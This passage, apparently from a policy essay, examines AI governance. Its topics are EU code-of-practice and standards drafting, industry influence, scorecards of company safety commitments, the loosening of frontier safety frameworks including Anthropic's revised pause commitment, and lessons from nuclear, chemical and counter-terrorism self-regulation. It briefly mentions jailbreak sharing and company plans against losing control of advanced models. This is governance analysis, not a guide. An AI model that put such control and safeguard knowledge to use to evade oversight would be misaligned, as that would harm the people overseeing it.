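The chairs of the safety chapter mentioned difficult trade-offs and legal constraints in their closing statement, and called the result "the best framework of its kind in the world". One of those constraints could explain the change on discrimination. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a weak model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a strong one. But this explanation is incomplete, because manipulation stayed on the compulsory list even though weaker models can also manipulate people.

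The final text's definition of best practice can also give private cooperation legal weight. It covers the methods "accepted amongst providers" of the most advanced models as the best available, so if those companies agree on a testing method in a closed forum, they help decide what the term means in the code. The code limits this power by often requiring the state of the art, which it defines as going beyond best practice. A regulator could therefore demand more than the companies have accepted, but only if it has experts who know what more is possible. The chairs wanted the AI Office to expand its safety unit to 100 people.

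### Who signed, and what a signature does

Kroet (2025) reported in August that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had refused to sign any part of the code.

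Companies can choose whether to sign the code, and can withdraw their signature at any time according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but the AI Act binds them either way. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance with the act. The Commission says it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the code. Meta, which has not signed, has to prove its compliance in some other way, which is likely to take more work. The AI Office was due to gain enforcement powers over new models in August 2026 and over existing ones in 2027.

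Because signing the code was voluntary, companies had leverage during the drafting. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before the text was final. Officials who wanted well-known companies to sign had a reason to accommodate the others. Nemitz and Oueslati pointed out that the Commission could have adopted the code without the companies' signatures and made it the official measure of compliance. Campaigners could make no similar threat, because the Commission did not need their signatures. It did lose some credibility when Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process.

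Companies that signed the code also have a continuing role in how officials interpret it. They can join a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the commitments and may comment on official guidance. Werner (2026), in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, reports that the office publishes a list of members, registers the meetings and issues high-level summaries, subject to commercial confidentiality. This is more than the Frontier Model Forum publishes about its private exchange. Copyright holders are not members of the taskforce, although it may ask outsiders for their views. Its fourth meeting, in July 2026, covered what companies must tell them about the programs that collect training data from websites, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

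### The committee that writes the AI Act's standards

For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the AI Act relies on harmonised standards. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding part of the law. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards through a joint committee called JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. Their members are the national standards bodies of European countries.

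CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's participants, so Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) compiled one, mainly from LinkedIn. It found 143 people described, by themselves or others, as taking part. It also examined three of the national committees that send delegations to JTC 21, and cited an older study of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

| Committee | Industry | Academics | Civil society |
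|---|---|---|---|
| **JTC 21, 143 people identified** | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| **France** | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| **Britain, 89 members** | More than half | About 20% | 2% |
| **Netherlands, 52 members** | 58% | No figure | No figure |
| **ISO standards in general, 2004** | About half, including consultants | Under 10% | 3% |

The JTC 21 figure is uncertain. The European Commission told the investigators that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, the list missed 57 of them, and the true share from companies and consultancies could be between 39% and 68%. The Commission nevertheless acknowledged in January 2025 that industry was still in the majority. A year later, it told the Ombudsman that a survey begun in March 2025 showed civil society, public authorities, academics and independents making up more than half.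 The survey results are on a platform that requires a login, and they may depend on whether a self-employed consultant with corporate clients counts as independent.

The voting rules are a clearer source of inequality. Consumer, environmental, trade union and small-business organisations have a legal right to take part, but only the national delegations vote. A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch and argue for the same position in each. One expert recalled that people from seven countries voiced similar opinions, and it then emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations. These employees must present their national committee's agreed position rather than their own, but they also help to form that position.

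Taking part can be slow and expensive, even for those with a right to attend. They have to pay for travel and need staff who know the procedure. One non-profit expert waited nine months for access to documents. Most of the experts consulted by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said civil society faces prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation.

The EU pays some of the cost through annual grants, which average €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). The grants must cover every subject on which Europe sets standards. At an assumed €90,000 per employee, ETUC's grant would pay for four people. Still, the funded groups have gained some influence. Small Business Standards, which received €1.65 million, leads the working group on risk management and quality management,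 and ETUC leads the group on inclusiveness.

The Commission wanted the standards in 2025, but by February 2026 it had not cited any and was considering guidance to fill the gap. To save time, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional and temporary measures. Critics quoted by CMS, a law firm, objected that a smaller drafting group and compressed steps would weaken consensus. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a new calendar set strict time limits for resolving comments. Such a deadline hurts a group with one specialist more than a company with ten. EU lawmakers have since postponed many of the act's toughest duties, which gives the committee more time.

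### The international committee and the meaning of risk

JTC 21 takes some of its material from SC 42, the AI committee that ISO runs with the International Electrotechnical Commission. At the start of 2025, a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. No recent count of SC 42's members exists. People who attended both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that big technology companies dominated SC 42 even more than JTC 21. The civil society groups that have a right to attend JTC 21 have no automatic right to attend SC 42.

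SC 42 had already produced ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. US companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. The standard's definition of risk covers risks to the organisation itself, whereas the act is concerned with health, safety and fundamental rights.

Suppose an employer's software wrongly rejects 500 disabled applicants a year, and the developer could fix it for €2 million. If the developer expects the fault to cost €300,000 in complaints and lost sales, a standard based on risk to the organisation gives it a reason not to fix the fault. Under the AI Act, the harm to the applicants counts even if none of them complains.

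The Commission concluded that the international standard was unsuitable, and the European experts went through it line by line to decide what they could keep. According to an expert who sat on both committees, nobody had challenged the definition in SC 42 until people in JTC 21 read it alongside the law. This is good evidence that the choice of forum can affect a standard's content. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some participants suspected that large companies welcomed the delay, but they offered no proof.

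### Whether unequal access changed the results

The evidence of unequal access is strong. The Commission itself describes separate workshops for companies, and the voting rules of the standards committees are public. It is much harder to show that different access would have produced different rules.

The discrimination case comes closest, because Google and Microsoft asked for a specific change and it appeared in the next draft. But they made the request in papers sent to EU member states, so opening the workshops to everyone might not have stopped them. Several other pressures pushed in the same direction, including the Commission's wish to appear friendly to innovation, the US government's objections to the code and the legal definition of systemic risk. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence and focuses on requests that succeeded. A fairer test would count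 every request from companies and from civil society, and compare how many of each the chairs accepted.

The industry probably did not completely capture the process, since some results went against the companies. Meta objected to the final code and refused to sign it. Technology businesses also asked the Commission to delay enforcement of the act, and the Commission said at the time that it would not, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

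Researchers have measured influence on outcomes in older fields. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, compared almost 1,700 public comments with more than 30 rules that US agencies then issued. The agencies appeared to change their rules to suit business commenters but not other groups, and business had more influence when it sent a larger share of the comments. This may be because businesses wrote better comments or asked for smaller changes. But everyone had the same formal right to comment, so the study suggests that equal access may not be enough for equal influence.

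### Why some sessions stay closed

Companies have two good reasons to keep some meetings private. A transcript explaining how a model helped a tester design a pathogen could help an attacker, and a full description of a safeguard could reveal trade secrets. The Frontier Model Forum restricts sharing largely for the same reasons.

The reasons for secrecy apply to particular details and seldom to a whole meeting. People can debate whether discrimination belongs on a compulsory list without knowing the wording of a jailbreak. A discussion of copyright may involve trade secrets about training data, but the chairs could hear those in private and hold the rest of the discussion in public.

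CEN and CENELEC, two formal standards bodies, sell standards through their members, and the Commission argues that publishing preparatory documents would harm the two bodies' commercial interests. Their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else attended a meeting, or who those people work for, without permission. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert.

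Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. The EU's highest court has ruled that the public interest requires access to finished harmonised standards, but it has not decided whether the same applies to agendas and minutes, as noted in her office's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). On 25 November 2026 Anjinho found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission properly reviews the standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness, according to the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026).

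### What each remedy costs in candour

Publishing each participant's employer would do little harm, since many members of JTC 21 already advertise their role on LinkedIn. It would also help readers judge agreement among speakers, for example when four of them work for one company. The Commission rejected a broader proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups, because those rules ban conflicts of interest and would exclude AI companies and their expertise. That is a fair objection to the ban, but a committee can disclose conflicts without excluding anyone who has them.

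Publishing full minutes would reduce candour the most, because an engineer is less likely to admit that a safeguard failed if a journalist or a rival can read about it the next day. Companies also have legal reasons for caution, since the subscribers who sued four developers in September 2026 built their case on public statements. Publishing a record of the agenda, the options considered and the decision, without speakers' names, would reduce candour less. It could also help the companies show that they never discussed release dates.

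Civil society representatives can attend closed sessions if they accept the same confidentiality rules as everyone else. Companies may speak a little less freely in front of a critic, and the representatives can't tell their own members everything they hear. The representatives also need independent funding, for the same reason that some experts want to separate the funding of standards from the companies that must follow them.

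Giving civil society groups seats on a body doesn't guarantee them influence. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to bring companies and non-profits together on responsible AI, and they gave outsiders half the board seats. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned in October 2020. It said that civil society's role in the partnership was shrinking, and that it had not seen the partnership change the companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now was also campaigning for a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, which the partnership was unlikely to support because its members included sellers of the technology. Other non-profits stayed, so this was only one member's judgement, though it was based on experience inside the partnership.

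A board with a public majority does less to discourage candour, because directors can decide which harms to study without hearing how a jailbreak works. In the example with four shortlisted tests, such a board would help only if it could also add tests to the shortlist. Critics still complain that FINRA favours the firms that fund it, even though its board has a public majority.

Karen Yeung, a law professor, and her co-author Shaw want to take the most contested subjects away from private committees and have the Commission lead the drafting, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The Commission can write such "common specifications" under the AI Act, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

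Public comment periods interfere least with confidential discussion, because participants can still speak freely in private and publish only the draft. JTC 21 lets anyone in a member country comment on its drafts. But outsiders see the text only after others have settled its structure, and the American evidence suggests that businesses may still have more influence. A duty to publish reasoned replies would reduce that advantage. For example, a committee that moved discrimination to an optional list would have to say which part of the law required the change, and campaigners could challenge that reason without knowing who had argued for it in the meeting.

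## Whether shared practices change what companies do

Even a fairly drafted standard achieves little if companies ignore it or would have behaved the same way without it. To show that an agreement changed conduct, researchers have to compare what companies did before and after signing, and preferably compare them with similar companies that didn't sign. Most research on AI pledges looks only at what signatories did after signing.

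### The 2023 White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments to the Biden administration. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems. Two researchers separately answered every question, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest with their colleagues.

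The 16 companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. They scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

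Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and audio, partly because those without models that generate images or audio got the points automatically. All 16 companies also got a point for belonging to a forum that shares information, because all had joined the US safety institute's consortium, but only seven could show that a forum they belonged to passed on information about risks.

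The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. This doesn't show that the Forum improved them, because it admits only companies that already have a record of safety work, and its members include some of the richest companies in the world, which can afford staff to write documents.

A study of public documents can also make a company look less safe or safer than it is. A company that guards its model weights well but sensibly keeps the details secret gets the same score of zero as one that leaves them exposed. A company can publish a promise and then break it. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, which summarizes a model's abilities and test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment and whether they would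 have done it anyway.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because each signatory had to publish a safety framework by February 2025. When the deadline passed, The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original 16 signatories had not fully kept their promises. Twenty companies eventually signed, and 12 had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, as having broken their promise to publish one.

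Nine of the 12 frameworks appeared after the summit, which is fairly good evidence that a public deadline made some companies write one. But their contents scored poorly in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which rated all 12 on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something, and the median score was 18%.

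Eight companies appear in both studies:

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 83% | 33% |
| **Anthropic** | 80% | 34% |
| **Google** | 77% | 20% |
| **Microsoft** | 73% | 18% |
| **Amazon** | 67% | 18% |
| **Meta** | 67% | 21% |
| **Nvidia** | 50% | 16% |
| **Cohere** | 43% | 8% |

The criteria in the last column were deliberately far more demanding, so the lower scores don't mean that the companies got worse. Nine of the 12 frameworks scored zero for finding kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified, and the other three scored at most 10%. The median score for protection against losing control of a model was 6%. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall comes from leaving out practices that at least one rival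 had already promised. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

The newest scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), adds information that companies don't normally publish. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, including answers to a survey. Five companies had answered the survey for the first time in the previous edition (Cumming, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, 2025). Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The best grade for sharing information was a B+, while the best for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of far more powerful AI, was a D+. The institute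 campaigns for tighter limits on AI, which may make its judgements harsher.

Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, yet it ranked higher in the index than xAI and Mistral, which did. The Future of Life Institute attributes Alibaba's rating largely to Chinese regulation rather than to leadership by the company. This is only one rough comparison, but it suggests that regulation can influence a company's safety practices more than a voluntary pledge does.

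### Why the frameworks look alike

The published frameworks have become similar in outline. METR, which proposed such policies in 2023, found that all 12 included safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a procedure for updates. Eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and nine stated when the company would hold back a release. Most covered biological weapons and hacking.

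The order of events suggests that companies imitated each other before they coordinated through the Forum. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and Anthropic (2026) claims that the policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. Anthropic has an interest in taking the credit, but the dates are consistent with its claim. All three companies already belonged to the Forum, but it didn't begin work on frameworks until after the Seoul summit.

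The EU's code of practice and California's Senate Bill 53 require certain developers to have a framework. Both date from 2025, after the first frameworks appeared, so their drafters could copy what companies had already published. These rules can't explain why companies first adopted frameworks, but they may explain why companies keep them. A developer covered by the California law can no longer abolish its framework when it becomes inconvenient.

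The Forum's own influence is harder to find. Six of the 12 companies that published frameworks were not members. On the scores from Stelling and colleagues, members averaged 24% and non-members 14%, but members also scored higher on the White House commitments. In METR's comparison, all six members but only one of the six non-members said they would test a model hard enough to bring out its full abilities. Shared advice on testing may have caused this difference, but so may the members' larger testing teams.

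The Forum seems to have helped companies agree on which topics to cover more than on what to promise. If it were spreading best practice effectively, its members should also have copied each other's strongest commitments, but on governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, Anthropic scored 49% and Google DeepMind 12%.

### How companies loosened their promises

Companies can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven companies. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Companies also added 173 commitments. If every addition counts as an improvement, a little under half of all the changes loosened the frameworks.

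When companies published accounts of their revisions, those accounts did not specifically identify 64% of the changes, though they named the general subject in about half of those cases. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding for the study, including for Anthropic's own policy. No second person independently checked the results, but Zhu published the data so that others can check them.

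xAI's revision shows how a few words can matter. In February 2025 its draft framework committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, xAI said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. The final version also dropped specific thresholds from the draft, and Grok 4, released in July, had scored above the draft's thresholds for hacking, according to Stelling and colleagues. Google DeepMind removed a numerical example from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It had previously given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example, but now refers only to "historical rates".

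Google DeepMind also began allowing itself to consider how much a model adds to the risk that competitors' models already pose. This is reasonable for a single release, since holding back a model protects few people if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if each company may release a model 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market, five successive releases could raise the risk by 61% without any company breaking a rule.

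The California law has not clearly stopped companies from loosening their commitments. It requires a company to justify a material change to its framework within 30 days, but lets the company decide how strict the framework should be. Zhu found that 78% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them before the law took effect in January 2026, and 72% did afterwards, but there were too few revisions for the difference to mean much. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes such voluntary commitments as self-referential, because companies define safety, judge whether they have achieved it and revise the definition on their own.

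### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic made the best-known revision. In its earlier policy, it publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if it couldn't build those safeguards in time. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this commitment with two lists: safeguards it plans to maintain whatever its rivals do, and stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, states of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

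Anthropic's reason is the collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful developer will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". It also found that its thresholds were less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time those studies ended.

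Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving models that could do or greatly speed up the work of large research teams. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. The second promise may rarely apply. If each of four competitors independently has an 80% chance of providing convincing evidence, the chance that all four do is 41%.

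Anthropic has made its most expensive precautions depend on its estimate of the chance that its rivals will be careful, which is *p* in the earlier example with two developers. A forum could help by letting an inspector confirm what each company is doing, but one in which companies only describe their own safeguards would probably not provide the "strong evidence" that Anthropic requires.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, pointed out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to reduce its safeguards if a competitor reached the same abilities without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Williams and Freund came to prefer that Anthropic honestly change its promise rather than leave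 in place one it wouldn't keep, and they valued its new public reports on overall risk. But they worried that the company was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Anthropic can't have prompted all of these changes, because Google DeepMind had already made its allowance for competitors' risks in 2025. Anthropic's change is hard to reconcile with its Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks it can't keep below its thresholds, although each company chooses its own thresholds under the Seoul commitments.

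Anthropic kept its existing protections, and their history is some of the best evidence that a written commitment can change what a company does. The company says its old policy led it to develop better filters for blocking requests about chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. This is the company's own account, and it concerns a policy that Anthropic wrote alone. The history also suggests that such commitments have limits, since Anthropic kept the promises that were practical to meet and withdrew the one that might have required it to stop.

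### How nuclear operators inspect each other

The US nuclear industry has run a much more demanding system for more than four decades. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, and every company that operated a US nuclear plant joined.

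The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each US nuclear plant about every two years. The team, which includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, spends around two weeks watching operators work, examining equipment and reviewing records. INPO then rates the plant from one (best) to five (worst). The public doesn't see the reports, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and few want to explain a poor rating to their peers.

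A poor rating also costs money. Nuclear operators insure their plants through a company they own together, which considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, also requires all operators to contribute to compensation if the damages from an accident at any plant exceed that plant's own cover. A careful company therefore has a financial reason to care how other operators run their reactors.

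In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but it had not changed enough. After the shutdown, INPO told the owner's board that the company's recovery plans were inadequate, and the top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the government had acted.

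The industry's record improved. In 1980 a typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by 2000 it had fewer than one. Over the same period, reactors' output rose from about 56% of the maximum possible to about 88%. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and utilities had a commercial reason to keep reactors running. The system can also miss serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, which neither INPO nor the government's inspectors had caught.

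Sharing practices was also easier for INPO's members than it is for AI companies, because most utilities in the 1980s had a regional monopoly. An engineer who showed a visitor from another company how to fix a pump wasn't helping a rival take customers.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried self-regulation without most of these supports. Its US trade association launched the Responsible Care programme after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Nash writes in a book from the US National Academies that trade associations impose codes of practice in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe. Members of the association had to accept codes on matters such as pollution, accident prevention and communication with local residents, but in the early years no outsider had to check compliance. Gunningham (1994),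 in *Policing Pollution*, identified collective action problems in the programme.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members became cleaner. They followed about 1,500 chemical companies, members and non-members, from 1987, two years before the programme began, to 1996. Their data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the toxic emissions that US law requires factories to report. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each factory's emissions with what they would expect from a factory of its size in the same line of business.

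The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than comparable companies that stayed out. Members improved more slowly than non-members, which is surprising because dirtier companies usually have more cheap improvements left to make. The programme didn't make members improve faster. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

Membership may have helped polluting companies by letting them share the programme's good reputation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, calls this problem adverse selection, and also discusses companies that join and then make little effort. An AI company could likewise use its membership of a forum to benefit from the forum's reputation.

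Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), found that the programme did reduce accidents at members' factories. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and can hurt its staff, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Voluntary codes may work better when ignoring them would harm the company itself.

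The industry also changed Responsible Care. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new compulsory security programme included third-party checks. Lenox told the paper that the whole industry had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that, according to a federal report, the research directly helped Responsible Care to improve. He and Lenox could do the research only because the law required members and non-members to publish the same data, and no comparable record exists for AI companies.

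### The counter-terrorism database

Technology companies have their own precedent in the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. It runs a database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints calculated from images or videos. A company that finds a terrorist recruitment video can add its hash to the database without sending anyone the video. Another member's software can then recognise a copy, even a slightly altered one, and that member decides whether to remove it.

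This is close to how AI companies share jailbreaks. It helps small platforms recognise material they could not have found alone, and it helps all platforms react faster in an emergency. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook shared fingerprints of more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video through the database. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies from its own platform in the first 24 hours, including 1.2 million that it blocked before anyone could see them. GIFCT then created a protocol for alerting members during an attack, and later became an independent organisation.

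Outsiders couldn't check whether the fingerprints were correct. Only members could search the database, and a fingerprint doesn't show whether it came from a recruitment video, a news report about that video or a recording that a human rights group had saved as evidence of a war crime. An auditor needs the original, but members didn't have to keep it, and possessing it may be illegal in some countries. If 1% of 300,000 fingerprints were mistakes, several platforms could block 3,000 legitimate images and videos, and the people who posted them might never learn why.

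GIFCT publishes totals and broad categories, which show that companies use the database but not whether this reduces the number of people terrorists reach. The categories were also contentious. The database at first concentrated on groups on a United Nations sanctions list, which left out most of the far right, and GIFCT widened its scope only after Christchurch and similar attacks. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar problem with jailbreaks, but an auditor with permission can run an old jailbreak on a member's current model and see whether it still works.

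### Which conditions AI meets

The older programmes differ in several ways that probably affected their results:

| | INPO | Early Responsible Care | GIFCT | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared liability** | Pooled insurance and compensation | Reputation only | Reputation only | Reputation only |
| **Inspection** | Teams visit every plant | No required outside checks | No outside audit of the fingerprints | Auditors promised, with no common method |
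| **Sanctions** | Higher premiums and pressure from peers | Rare | Loss of membership | Fines in California and the EU |
| **Public authority** | Can close a plant | Enforced pollution laws, not the codes | Some governments can order removal | Strongest in the EU; no US federal licence |
| **Data outsiders can check** | Shutdowns and output | Toxic emissions | Totals only | Mostly the companies' own documents |

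Public authorities in some places can now back AI safety practices with fines. The California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. A company with revenue of $68 billion a year, like the one in the earlier example about the cost of standards, takes in that much in about eight minutes. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, which for the same company would be about $2 billion. The EU's penalty for rushing, *f*, could therefore change a company's decision if officials can detect a violation and are willing to impose a large fine.

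Inspection of AI companies is still developing. Signatories of the White House Accord promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and Anthropic has separately committed to an outside review about once a year. That review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe. INPO's teams watch people operate nuclear plants. An equivalent team at an AI company would need to run its own tests on unreleased models and talk to the engineers who built the safeguards, and its results would have to be comparable between companies.

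AI companies have almost no shared liability. An accident at one would hurt the others' reputations, but they would not have to pay for it. Suppose five developers agreed to split the cost of a disaster equally, and one of them had a 1% chance each year of causing $5 billion of damage. Each of the other four would expect to lose $10 million a year, which is a good reason to demand an inspection. But the careless company would pay only a fifth of the damage it caused, so sharing alone would make carelessness cheaper. The nuclear operators' insurer reduces this problem by basing premiums partly on inspection results.

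### Fewer companies and faster change

Supporters of voluntary cooperation can reply that only a handful of companies build frontier models, while Responsible Care had nearly 200 members, most of them unknown to the public. Journalists, customers and former employees watch all the frontier AI companies closely, so one that breaks a promise can't count on going unnoticed. In the repeated version of the two-developer example, cooperation depends on noticing when a rival rushes, which should be easier with six companies than with 200.

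A small group has disadvantages too. A forum that expelled OpenAI or Google would lose much of its value, whereas Responsible Care could have expelled one of its 200 chemical companies with little effect. Members of an AI forum therefore have less reason to fear punishment. The AI companies also compete directly with each other, unlike the nuclear utilities. And the publicity hasn't stopped several of the most closely watched developers from weakening their promises to pause.

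The speed of AI development is a stronger reason to avoid fixed rules. Tests become outdated within months, and a law that names one may require companies to keep running it long after it stops being useful. Companies need to revise their methods, and some of the changes Zhu counted as weakenings may have been sensible corrections. But speed also makes unsupervised promises less reliable. INPO could visit a reactor every two years because the reactor changed little between visits. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so an annual reviewer would first have to establish which version applied on which day.
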